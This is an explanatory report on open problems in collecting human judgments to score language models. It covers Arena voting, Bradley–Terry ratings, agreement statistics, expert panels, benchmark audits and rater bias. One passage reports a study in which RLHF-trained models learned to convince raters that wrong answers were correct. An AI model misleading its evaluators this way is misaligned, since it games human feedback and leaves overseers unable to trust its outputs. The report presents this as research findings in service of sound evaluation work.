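# Open problems in obtaining high-quality human annotations for evaluating language models

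## How human judgments are turned into scores for language models

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. A computer can check the replies to some prompts, such as arithmetic problems with one right answer or coding tasks with tests the code must pass. Many other prompts, such as requests for a cover letter or an argument about school reform, have no single right answer. Replies to them can be good in several ways, and two sensible readers may rank the same two replies differently. The usual way to score models on such prompts is to show people the models' replies, collect a large number of judgments, and fit one number per model to those judgments. This report calls the people who judge replies raters (many papers say "annotators"), whether they are volunteers, paid workers or specialists.

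Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave several reasons in *Chatbot Arena* for not relying on fixed tests with an answer key. The questions are not open-ended. The tests also stay the same for years, so they can leak into the text developers use to train new models. And for many complex tasks, a definitive right answer is hard to establish or does not exist.

Developers can also have one language model grade another instead of using people. This is fast and cheap, but someone still has to check the model's grades, usually by comparing them with human votes. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) noted that the most popular automatic benchmarks of the time (AlpacaEval, WildBench, MixEval and Arena-Hard) all supported their metrics by reporting a high correlation with the votes on one public website. A flaw in those votes would therefore spread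 to the automatic evaluators, and the high correlation would not reveal it.

### Where the raters come from

That website is Arena, called LMArena until January 2026 and Chatbot Arena before that. It is the largest open platform, a public site where anyone can submit prompts and vote on the answers. Visitors use the models for free and are not paid. In 2025, LMArena told its users that unpaid votes are good because they come from "intrinsic motivation". The company was describing its own visitors, and in 2024 Zhao and colleagues knew of no study of what the average visitor to such a site wants or does.

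A second source is the paid crowd, people who do small tasks for small fees on a labour market such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A third is experts, whom an organisation picks for their knowledge or training, but who work slowly. To check the public's votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley judge 160 pairs of answers and look up the facts with a search engine, and each pair took three to five minutes. Crowd workers and experts can both form a closed panel, a group of raters whom someone has recruited, checked and usually paid.

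The task can look much the same whoever performs it. In NVIDIA's arena tool, for instance, annotators also compare two unnamed models' outputs for the same input. They can mark a preference as strong or ordinary, call a tie, mark both outputs as bad, or skip the comparison.

### One vote, from prompt to leaderboard

A visitor to Arena types a prompt. The site samples two models, sends the prompt to both, and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. If the visitor can't decide from the first answers, they can continue the conversation with both models. They then vote for one of the answers, "tie", or "both are bad". Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than scores out of ten because strangers don't share a standard for scoring, and because an easy task attracts more votes.

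Arena shows the models' names immediately after each vote. It then draws new models for the next response (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the official rankings. Votes do not count in the mode where visitors choose the two models themselves. A model can still reveal its identity by mentioning its own name or its maker's, so the platform's founders used a keyword filter to remove conversations containing such names.

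The visit leaves a record of the prompt, the two answers, the names of the two models, and the choice, but not the reason for the choice. Only one person judges each pair of answers, because visitors write their own prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a catalogue entry for a set of 128,287 Arena comparisons, notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models.

Arena typically picks public models with equal probability, with adjustments such as showing new and leading models more often, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it goes on the leaderboard.

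The scale is hard to match by other means. Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users in January 2024, and the total passed two million that October. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November 2026 covers 9,241,799 votes and 427 models. At the Berkeley students' pace of four minutes a vote, that many judgments would take more than 600,000 hours. The platform also ranks models that make images and video or search the web. In *$100M in eight months*, the chief executive, Angelopoulos, gave totals for the whole platform in June 2026 of 10 million visitors a month, 700 million conversations and over 82 million votes, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

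### The Bradley–Terry score

Arena's nine million votes cover 427 models, which form 90,951 possible pairs. An even spread would give each pair about a hundred votes, but the votes are spread unevenly. Many old models were removed from the site before newer ones were added, so visitors could not compare the two. Arena therefore needs a way to place two models on one scale even if no visitor ever compared them.

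It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have applied to paired comparisons since 1952. Each model i gets a score s_i, and the probability that a rater prefers i to j depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_j − s_i)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have an expected win rate of 50%. A win rate of p corresponds to a gap of 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)) points. For example, a model that wins 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1, and the base-10 logarithm of 1.5 is 0.176, so the gap is about 70 points. A gap of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, or 91%.

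The scale of 400 is a convention from chess ratings. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces Arena's notebook code, which uses this scale with a base of 10 and a starting value of 1,000. Arena calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic". Chiang and colleagues write the same relation with e in place of 10.

On the November 2026 leaderboard, the formula predicts nearly even matchups among the top fifteen models. The first model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has 1,527 points and the second, Gemini 4 Argon, has 1,520, which gives Carbon a predicted win rate of about 51%. Carbon's predicted win rate is still only 55% against the fifteenth model, which is 34 points behind.

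A computer program searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It does this by minimizing the sum of the penalties for each vote, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. In 2023, Arena extended the method to ties by counting each one as half a win and half a loss, so a "60% win rate" may consist of 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses out of a hundred. The current method can also adjust for the style of the answers.

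The score is purely relative. Adding 50 points to every model's score does not change any prediction about which model raters will prefer, so a high score shows only that raters preferred a model's answers to the alternatives, not that the answers were good. When a visitor presses "both are bad", a relative score cannot record that judgment.

The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. The formula multiplies the odds (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so it predicts that raters will prefer A to C about 69% of the time. If they instead split evenly between A and C, perhaps because C is good at something that A and B both do badly, no three scores can reproduce all three results, and the fitted scores can only approximate them.

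Before December 2023 Arena used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits a player who improves. Most models do not change once released, and Arena had every vote on file, so it could fit all the scores at once and ignore the order of the votes. The price is that a model must really stay the same. Some commercial models change behind an unchanged name, and with the switch Arena began to list the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 separately. They came out at 1,201 and 1,152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the *older* version. (Arena also considered duller explanations, such as a change in who was voting.)

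Scores can also be distorted when some models are compared more often than others. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of rating systems in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when the models had equal numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a ranking system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results, especially when the numbers were uneven. Arena weights the votes in the fit so that a pairing the site drew often does not count for more than one it drew rarely, and it states that this keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling. Weighting does not remove random error, so a model with 1,000 votes still has a much less certain score than one with 50,000.

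Each Arena score comes with a confidence interval, and since November 2025 Arena has also published a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. If three models are clearly ahead and six others overlap with it, the model may rank anywhere from fourth to tenth. The intervals cover only random variation in the votes, so a mistake shared by all the raters would not widen them.

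### Measuring whether raters agree

A Bradley–Terry score does not indicate whether two people who saw the same pair of answers would have made the same choice. Arena's records are little help either, because each prompt has only one rater. Measuring agreement requires giving the same items to several raters and comparing their choices.

The obvious measure is the share of items on which two raters agree, but it can mislead badly, because some agreement comes from chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A_o is the observed agreement and A_e the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

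κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. The estimate of A_e is how often the raters would agree if they chose independently, with each rater picking each option as often as they actually did.

Suppose two raters compare answers from models A and B, and agree on which is better in 70% of pairs. If each rater picks A half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If A is much stronger and each rater picks it 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.70 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, even though the raters still agree on 70% of pairs. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, gives a more extreme example.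 If 95% of items belong to one category, two raters will agree on 90.5% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than guessing.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. It uses the share of agreeing pairs of judgments on each item and computes chance agreement from all the raters' choices pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea by comparing observed with expected *disagreement*, which lets it handle missing ratings and treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

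The correction changes how one reads the evidence for Arena's votes. Chiang and colleagues found that the public agreed with their expert raters on 72% to 83% of the pairs, and they took this as a sign of decent quality. But the pairs were lopsided. In the contests between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13b, the public preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time and one expert did so 89% of the time. If every judgment was a plain choice between two models, chance would produce about 75% agreement between them, and the observed figure was 72.8%. By the same rough arithmetic the two experts had a kappa of about 0.5 with each other. (Ties would lower the level of chance agreement, so the true kappas may be higher.)

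This is less serious than it sounds, partly because high kappas are very hard to reach when most items fall in one category, as Artstein and Poesio explain. For a leaderboard, the right win rate also matters more than the right verdict on each pair, and the public and both experts put GPT-4-Turbo far ahead. Still, agreement of 72% to 83% is weaker support than it first appears.

Even when agreement is high, raters can all be wrong because they share a prejudice. Low agreement means either that some raters are doing the job badly or that the question has no answer on which careful people would agree.

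### Three kinds of poor vote

Zhao and colleagues based their account of what can go wrong on an open platform on that ambiguity. A careless vote, which they call "apathetic", is cast without really trying to judge, by a visitor who came for the free chatbot and clicks something to move on. An adversarial vote is meant to raise or lower a chosen model regardless of the quality of its answer, for example because the voter works for its developer. An arbitrary vote is sincere, but it concerns a question on which careful people have no shared basis for choosing. The researchers simulated careless and adversarial votes on 55,000 public Arena judgments and studied arbitrary ones with four student raters.

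Different kinds of bad votes affect scores differently. If 10% of the votes between two models are coin flips, a true win rate of 60% shrinks to 59%, and a gap of 70 points shrinks to about 63. Such careless voting moves scores closer together and makes the order of close models less certain, but it does not favour any model. If instead 10% of the votes between two equal models all go to one of them, its win rate rises to 55%. That is worth 35 points, slightly more than the distance between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, though real attackers would have to reach that share across many pairings.

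Arbitrary votes are harder to call a fault, and Zhao and colleagues argue that they are not noise. If raters split evenly because two models do equally well on a kind of question, the leaderboard should reflect that. These votes become a problem when such questions dominate the data and obscure the differences between the models on other questions.

A bored visitor, a developer's script and a thoughtful teacher may all vote for the left-hand answer to "How can the education system be improved?", and the record of prompt, answers and choice will be the same for each. Comparing raters' votes does not reliably distinguish the three, because thoughtful teachers also disagree with each other.

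A platform could learn more about its raters by verifying who they are, testing their attention, or asking them to explain each vote. These checks all take effort from unpaid visitors, who can close the page. Arena's founders kept the task light because extra effort reduces the number of votes. Zhao and colleagues therefore centre their paper on whether an open platform can be made reliable without giving up the scale of its user base.

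## Who is qualified to judge

Arena takes a vote from anyone who opens the page. The organiser of a closed panel can select raters before they judge anything, usually with some mix of these filters:

| Filter | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate on a labour market | Whether past employers accepted the worker's tasks | Employers may accept work without checking it, and the earlier tasks may have been easier |
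| Language or country requirement | Whether the rater claims to know the language, or lives where people speak it | How well the rater follows a long or technical text |
| Degree requirement | Whether the rater once studied the field | Whether the rater knows the answer to this particular question |
| Credential check | Whether a claimed identity, job or licence is genuine | How carefully the rater judges |
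| Qualification test | Whether the rater can do a sample of the task | Effort after the test, and tasks unlike the sample |
| Training | Whether the rater has understood the instructions, if a quiz follows | Knowledge that takes years to acquire |

A qualification test most closely resembles the work, but someone has to supply the right answers. A request for a cover letter has no right answer, so a test built on such requests can only measure whether the candidate agrees with the organiser's staff. Annotators who pass may also put in less effort later, so some organisers mix gold questions (items with a known answer) into the work.

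OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on real office work from 44 occupations, shows how strict screening can be (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Task writers needed at least four years in their occupation and a record of promotion and management. They then had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten applicants succeeded, and the average writer had 14 years of experience. OpenAI recruited other professionals from the same occupations to grade the results.

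Other tests describe their experts mainly by their schools and employers. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), which relies on professionals to write prompts and marking criteria, lists the medical schools that trained its doctors and hospitals where they have worked, such as Mount Sinai. This is good evidence that the doctors know medicine, but it doesn't show how often two of them would agree when marking the same answer.

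### What untrained raters miss

Clark and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked non-experts whether a person or a machine had written each of a series of stories, news articles and recipes. The non-experts did no better than chance (50%) when the machine was GPT-3. The researchers then tried quick training with detailed instructions, annotated examples, or human and machine texts side by side. Accuracy rose to 55% at best, and the improvement was not significant across the three kinds of text.

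People who can't tell machine text from human text may still be good judges of quality, since the two may be equally good. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska et al., 2021) tested judgments of quality more directly. Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rated stories written by people and by a model far weaker than current ones. The teachers' ratings distinguished the human stories from the model's, but the workers' ratings did not, even though the workers had passed strict qualification filters. The workers did better when they saw a model's story next to a human one, which is some support for side-by-side comparisons like Arena's.

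Both results concern old models, but crowd and expert ratings still differ. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Bavaresco and colleagues compared 11 language models with human raters on 20 tasks. The models' ratings correlated more closely with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. A developer who checks a model judge only against crowd workers may therefore overestimate how well it judges.

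### Expert prompts and expert raters

Arena has tried to get something like expert judgment from its public votes. On 5 November 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it launched Arena Expert, a separate leaderboard built from votes on the most demanding prompts. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes how a language model, DeepSeek-V3, estimates whether each prompt shows the reasoning and framing of a specialist. It tags about 5.5% of prompts as expert, without considering the models' answers or any information about the voter.

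LMArena often writes as if its tag for expert prompts identified expert users. *Studying the Frontier*, for example, describes how well models perform "with experts vs general users". But a hard question is weak evidence that the person asking could recognise a good answer. One of LMArena's examples of an expert prompt is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist. An economist might type that, but so might a student who has just met the theorem and can't tell a sound proof from a flawed one. Another example is a request for a probability to ten decimal places, which the user can't check without already having the number or working it out.

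Votes on prompts that LMArena tags as expert separate models more clearly than votes on prompts in general. LMArena took equal-sized random samples of votes and compared the score gap between the best and worst of the top 30 models. The gap averaged 56 points for all prompts, 66 for an older, looser category of hard prompts, and 84 for expert prompts. Guessing would have narrowed the gap, so votes on expert prompts must be more consistent than votes on the rest. But voters could still be consistently favoring the wrong thing, such as the answer that looks more thorough.

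Some models' ratings differ greatly between general and expert prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,460 and 1,465 on general prompts. On expert prompts they scored 1,545 and 1,440, so Opus would be expected to win about 65% of their contests. LMArena attributes such gaps to experts' higher standards. Harder questions might also expose bigger differences between models regardless of who votes, and the mix of subjects changes too, with mathematics and engineering making up a larger share of expert prompts. Having verified specialists and ordinary visitors judge the same answers would separate these explanations.

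LMArena compared its Expert leaderboard with GDPval, which professionals graded. Among the five models that appear in both, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first, Grok 4 fourth and GPT-4o last each time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, but they were four points apart on Arena, well within the margin of error. Opus ranked first on Arena only in its "thinking" version, and LMArena did not know which version GDPval had used. LMArena concludes that automatic tags on a large volume of public votes can approximate a carefully curated test.

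That is encouraging, but five models is a small sample, and some of them are far apart in ability. The comparison is also between rankings, so it can't show whether a visitor and a professional would agree about any particular answer. And it uses the professionals as the standard, so it matters how well they agree with each other.

### How far experts agree

GDPval's graders worked under conditions that few evaluations can match. Each grader received a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, then ranked the pieces and wrote a detailed justification. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For each of 220 tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues sampled three outputs from each model and had three graders compare each output with a human professional's work.

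Two graders of the same output agreed 71% of the time on average, with half credit given when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, partly because their work is easier to tell from a professional's and partly because of chance agreement, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who randomly picked the model's work at that rate would agree on about 78% of cases. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, they would agree on about 52%. The 71% average is therefore better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

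Patwardhan and colleagues did not use an agreement coefficient because they said the usual ones fit a scale of loss, tie and win less directly. But Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered scales and would have made the result easier to compare with others.

In a follow-up, the researchers took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and asked other experts how bad the model's work was. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. If GDPval had relied on one professional's verdict per task, its results would have depended a good deal on which professionals OpenAI happened to hire.

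Doctors show a similar pattern on a narrower question. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians mark whether a model's reply to a health query meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians across 29,511 cases, nearly all marked by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. This gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.36.

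Finding better physicians would probably achieve little. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the marks among its possible sources. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4%, so hardly any of the variation came from some physicians being stricter than others. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance.

Removing the marks of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians also agreed no better when working in their own specialty, but that test is weak because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had marked.

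Writing clearer prompts might reduce disagreement among raters more than finding better physicians would. A separate panel of physicians had labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty in them. The raters split on 28.0% of cases where the prompt left out relevant facts or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine was unsettled. Physicians seem able to agree on how a model should handle an open medical question if the prompt gives them enough information. However, these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

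Some of the remaining disagreement may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. No HealthBench physician marked the same case twice, so the size of that part is unknown. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If the HealthBench physicians are similarly inconsistent, no credential check will remove the noise, though averaging over more raters would reduce it.

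*ClinConsensus* (2026) found a comparable result among Chinese physicians. Two independent groups marked the same replies, from 23 model runs on 250 medical cases, and their agreement was substantial but uneven. The replies that were hard to judge were often broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which limits apply to a drug.

### When the rater cannot check the answer

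Two experts can agree and both be wrong. To measure how often that happens, someone has to establish the correct answers, as auditors have done for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. A computer grades the models' replies against an answer key, but the key depends on expert judgment.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, submitted over 70,000 questions for the exam, competing for $500,000 in prizes. About 13,000 of these questions stumped several leading models and went on to human reviewers, who all had a graduate degree in their field. After two rounds of review, the organisers offered bounties to people who reported errors. The paper on the exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

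A month later, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) published *HLE-Verified*, an audit of all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. A repair might fix an ambiguous question, a faulty explanation or a formatting error, so these figures do not mean that three quarters of the answers were wrong. After the repairs, the average accuracy of eight leading models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points across the whole exam, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or the official answer had been wrong. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those questions, they made up very roughly a quarter of the test.

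Some caution is warranted because the auditors work at Alibaba, which develops its own models, and they used models' answers to help find suspect questions. It is unsurprising that models scored better on questions that were corrected because of a model's answer. But human experts made the final decisions, and earlier independent audits had also reported wrong answers.

The way the organisers chose questions made their reviewers' job harder. A question generally reached human review only if the models' answers differed from the key, which is likely when the key is wrong. If just 5% of the 70,000 submissions had a wrong key and all of those passed this filter, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions the reviewers saw. A reviewer with a chemistry degree would have to catch them among problems that other specialists had designed to be as difficult as possible.

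The makers have responded with new versions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Scale Labs describes HLE-Rolling, which the Center for AI Safety keeps revising with comments from outside experts. Another version, HLE-Diamond, is a refined set of 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported results on it in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026).

Raters who compare two answers face the same difficulty, with no key that anyone could correct afterwards. Imagine that model A's answer is right, while model B's contains an error but reads better. Raters who notice the error vote for A. Raters who miss it go by the writing, and only 40% of them choose A. If c is the share who notice, then

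P(A wins) = c + (1 − c) × 0.4

When 90% of raters notice the other model's mistake, A wins 94% of the time. When 20% notice, A wins 52%, a lead of only 14 points on Arena's scale. When 5% notice, A wins 43% and trails by 49 points. The model that made the mistake ranks higher when fewer than one rater in six can see it. Below that level, the votes mostly measure how plausible an answer looks, and collecting more of them only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong result.

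Developers can unintentionally train a model to make errors that raters are less likely to catch. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards whatever raters like. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After this training, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing people. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points on reading comprehension questions and by 18 points on programming problems. The result may not hold for raters who have an hour and the right tools.

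Even without such training, errors become harder to see as models improve. In the machine translation data that Almaghout and colleagues studied, annotators mark each error in a passage as major or minor. Their agreement on the resulting score, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was well below 0.667, a common threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions. The researchers also measured how well two annotators' marks overlapped, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor errors, and 0.10 for which passages had no errors. As translation systems improve, their ranking depends increasingly on minor errors, which annotators agree on less than major ones.

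One possible solution is to give annotators AI assistance. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues (2025) in which annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment with AI assistance, compared with 0.5 without it. Their work also became more consistent and cost about a quarter less. Some of the added consistency may come from annotators accepting the same suggestions, and they may miss errors that the AI fails to flag. When the annotators are evaluating a language model, the AI assistant might also have the same weaknesses as that model.

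More time and checking don't settle every judgment. GDPval's graders had over an hour and all the reference files, but their agreement was only 71%. Zhai and colleagues audited Humanity's Last Exam using outside specialists, repeated attempts by several leading models, and a final ruling by their own experts. They added two independent repair teams for questions that looked repairable, but still could neither confirm nor fix 689 questions. For each of these, they recorded the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. Arena voters can call a tie, but they have no way to report that a question is beyond them.

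### How often papers say who the raters were

Readers can assess whether annotators were qualified only if researchers report who they were. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at leading natural language processing venues between 2018 and 2025. On a separate set of 41 hand-coded papers, the model matched the agreed labels about as well as two human coders matched each other.

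| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited the raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Guidelines that readers can consult | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Raters' training | 18.7% |

Most papers describe raters with a broad label, but few give the details that would show whether the label means much. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' sample may make reporting look better than it is across the field, because they searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mention annotation or human evaluation. Some researchers may still have trained their raters thoroughly without reporting it.

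Papers that use raters to evaluate models leave out details of recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than papers that use them to build datasets, and this gap lasted through the whole period. In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist that covers such details, but reporting was already improving before then and improved more slowly afterwards. The growing number of evaluation papers doesn't explain the slowdown, since reporting levelled off in dataset papers at about the same time.

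Even the 86.5% for expertise is uncertain. Expertise was one of the details on which the human coders agreed least, because they often had to infer from a vague description what kind of expert a paper had used.

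## What raters are asked, and the biases in their answers

After choosing raters, an organiser must decide what to ask them. The simplest request is an absolute rating, such as a mark from 1 to 5. This is quick, because the rater reads only one answer. A choice between two answers, as on Arena, takes more reading but needs no shared scale. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) repeats the common view that raters agree more on choices than on absolute scores because choosing is easier, but it reports no measurement of this.

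Raters can choose fairly consistently if they share a definition of "better". In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs on four set criteria and picked one of four labels, two of which were for different kinds of tie. All three gave the same label to 70 pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.71. The paper concludes that the task is "objectively decidable". But nobody judged the same pairs without the criteria, so the result doesn't show how much the criteria helped.

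### Breaking a judgment into parts

An organiser can ask raters for many small judgements of a long answer instead of one overall judgement. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles, testing whether each summary was faithful to its source. In one version, three raters scored the summary as a whole. In the other, the researchers split the summary into clauses, three raters judged whether the source supported each clause, and the score was the share of supported clauses. The table shows the typical standard deviation of the raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

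| Summaries | One overall mark | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with copying from the source restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of the gain comes from averaging. A rater who misjudges a few of twenty clauses will often err in both directions, so the errors cancel, which can't happen with a single overall mark. The largest gain, on stories, may also be partly due to a difference in raters, because the overall marks there came from an earlier study with its own annotators. Both methods put the summarising systems in the same order, so the finer format made the scores more precise but didn't change the ranking.

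It also took much longer. In a related test, raters needed a median of 41 seconds per clause, or about a quarter of an hour for a 227-word summary with roughly 23 clauses. Judging a random half of the clauses gave nearly the same order of summaries (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full set), but the spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%. Krishna and colleagues also tried automatically highlighting the source sentences that seemed relevant to each clause. The highlights sped up only the first few clauses, before raters knew the source. Overall, raters took slightly longer with them and were no more accurate.

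Raters can also mark the faulty passages, as the translation annotators in the previous section did. They then have to decide both whether something is an error and where it begins and ends, which may be partly why the translation annotators' marks overlapped so little. Dividing the text into segments beforehand means raters don't have to decide where errors begin and end.

Raters can also score an answer's qualities separately, such as relevance, structure and accuracy, instead of judging it passage by passage. In *Argument-Based Comparative Question Answering Evaluation Benchmark* (2025), two people scored 123 answers on 15 criteria. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the total score and averaged 0.71 across all the scores. This is good agreement, but each rater had to make 15 judgments per answer. Someone also has to decide how much each criterion counts, because simply adding the scores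 gives more weight to criteria with wider scales. Scoring an answer by its share of supported clauses has a similar problem, since it counts a wrong drug dose the same as a wrong adjective.

A rubric turns the criteria into yes/no questions written for one particular prompt. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers marked models' answers to open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams this way. They agreed on 94.5% of 200 marks, with a kappa of 0.82. HealthBench's physicians reached only about 0.36 with nearly the same format, so the gap probably comes from what the criteria asked. An exam rubric might ask whether the answer names a certain cause of a war, which two readers can simply check, while a medical one might ask whether the reply gave suitable advice. (The Brazilian sample is also small, with five models' answers to 11 questions.)

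Rubrics therefore move much of the difficulty from the rater to the person who writes the criteria. That suits a closed panel with a fixed set of prompts. On Arena, nearly every prompt is new, so someone or something would have to write a rubric for each one before the visitor voted.

### Written reasons and missing context

An organiser can also ask raters to justify each judgment. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) proposed this in *Why Is That Relevant?* for rating how relevant a web page is to a search, a task where raters often differ and the organiser can't see why. In a follow-up, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) found that requiring reasons made ratings more reliable across 10,000 judgments on Mechanical Turk, and that giving reasons took workers almost no extra time once they were used to the task.

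Giving reasons takes little effort only with practice, which a visitor who votes once on a public site doesn't get. Reasons also don't guarantee that raters will agree on difficult tasks, as GDPval's graders showed.

Sometimes raters disagree because they imagine different askers. "Is coffee good for you?" has one good answer for a healthy adult and another for someone with high blood pressure. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,580 prompts from five test sets, mostly Chatbot Arena. Three language models all classified 1,881 of the prompts as needing more context. The models then generated follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Human checkers reviewed a sample of these questions and considered about three quarters of them important.

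Crowd workers compared pairs of answers to 100 prompts, with and without the added context. Agreement rose by about 3 to 9 percentage points when both the models and the raters had the context, but the increase was statistically significant for only one of three model pairs. The raters also gave fewer reasons based on style, length or tone.

Agreement was low throughout, and close to chance for most of these comparisons. Malaviya and colleagues found that, on average, 66% to 71% of the three raters sided with the majority without context, and 74% to 76% did with it. Three people tossing coins between two answers would score 75% on this measure, or about 69% if each also called a tie one time in ten. Context increased the number of ties, which lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the real improvement may be somewhat larger than it looks.

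The context also reversed a ranking, but only when the models saw it as well as the raters. Without context, raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o on 49% of prompts and GPT-4o on 40%. When only the raters saw the context, Gemini still led by 51% to 41%. When the models also saw it and wrote new answers, GPT-4o led by 53% to 33%. The reversal is therefore mainly evidence that GPT-4o was better at adapting to a described user, and only very weak evidence that context changes how people judge a given answer.

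This format is also slow, because raters checked both answers against every follow-up question, about nine per prompt on average, before giving an overall preference. Some of the extra agreement may come from that checklist rather than from knowing more about the asker. The method is more useful for a panel that judges strangers' prompts than for an open platform, where the voter wrote the prompt and already knows the context.

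### Length and layout

More votes do not average out a preference that most voters share. Length is the best-measured example on Arena. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the research group that then ran the platform added four features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry fit: length, and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The formula then becomes

log-odds(left answer wins) = β_L − β_R + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4

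Here β_L and β_R are the strengths of the left and right models, each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the weight voters give that feature. For length, z starts from

(length_L − length_R) / (length_L + length_R)

and LMSYS then rescales it so that the features are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (word fragments) differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

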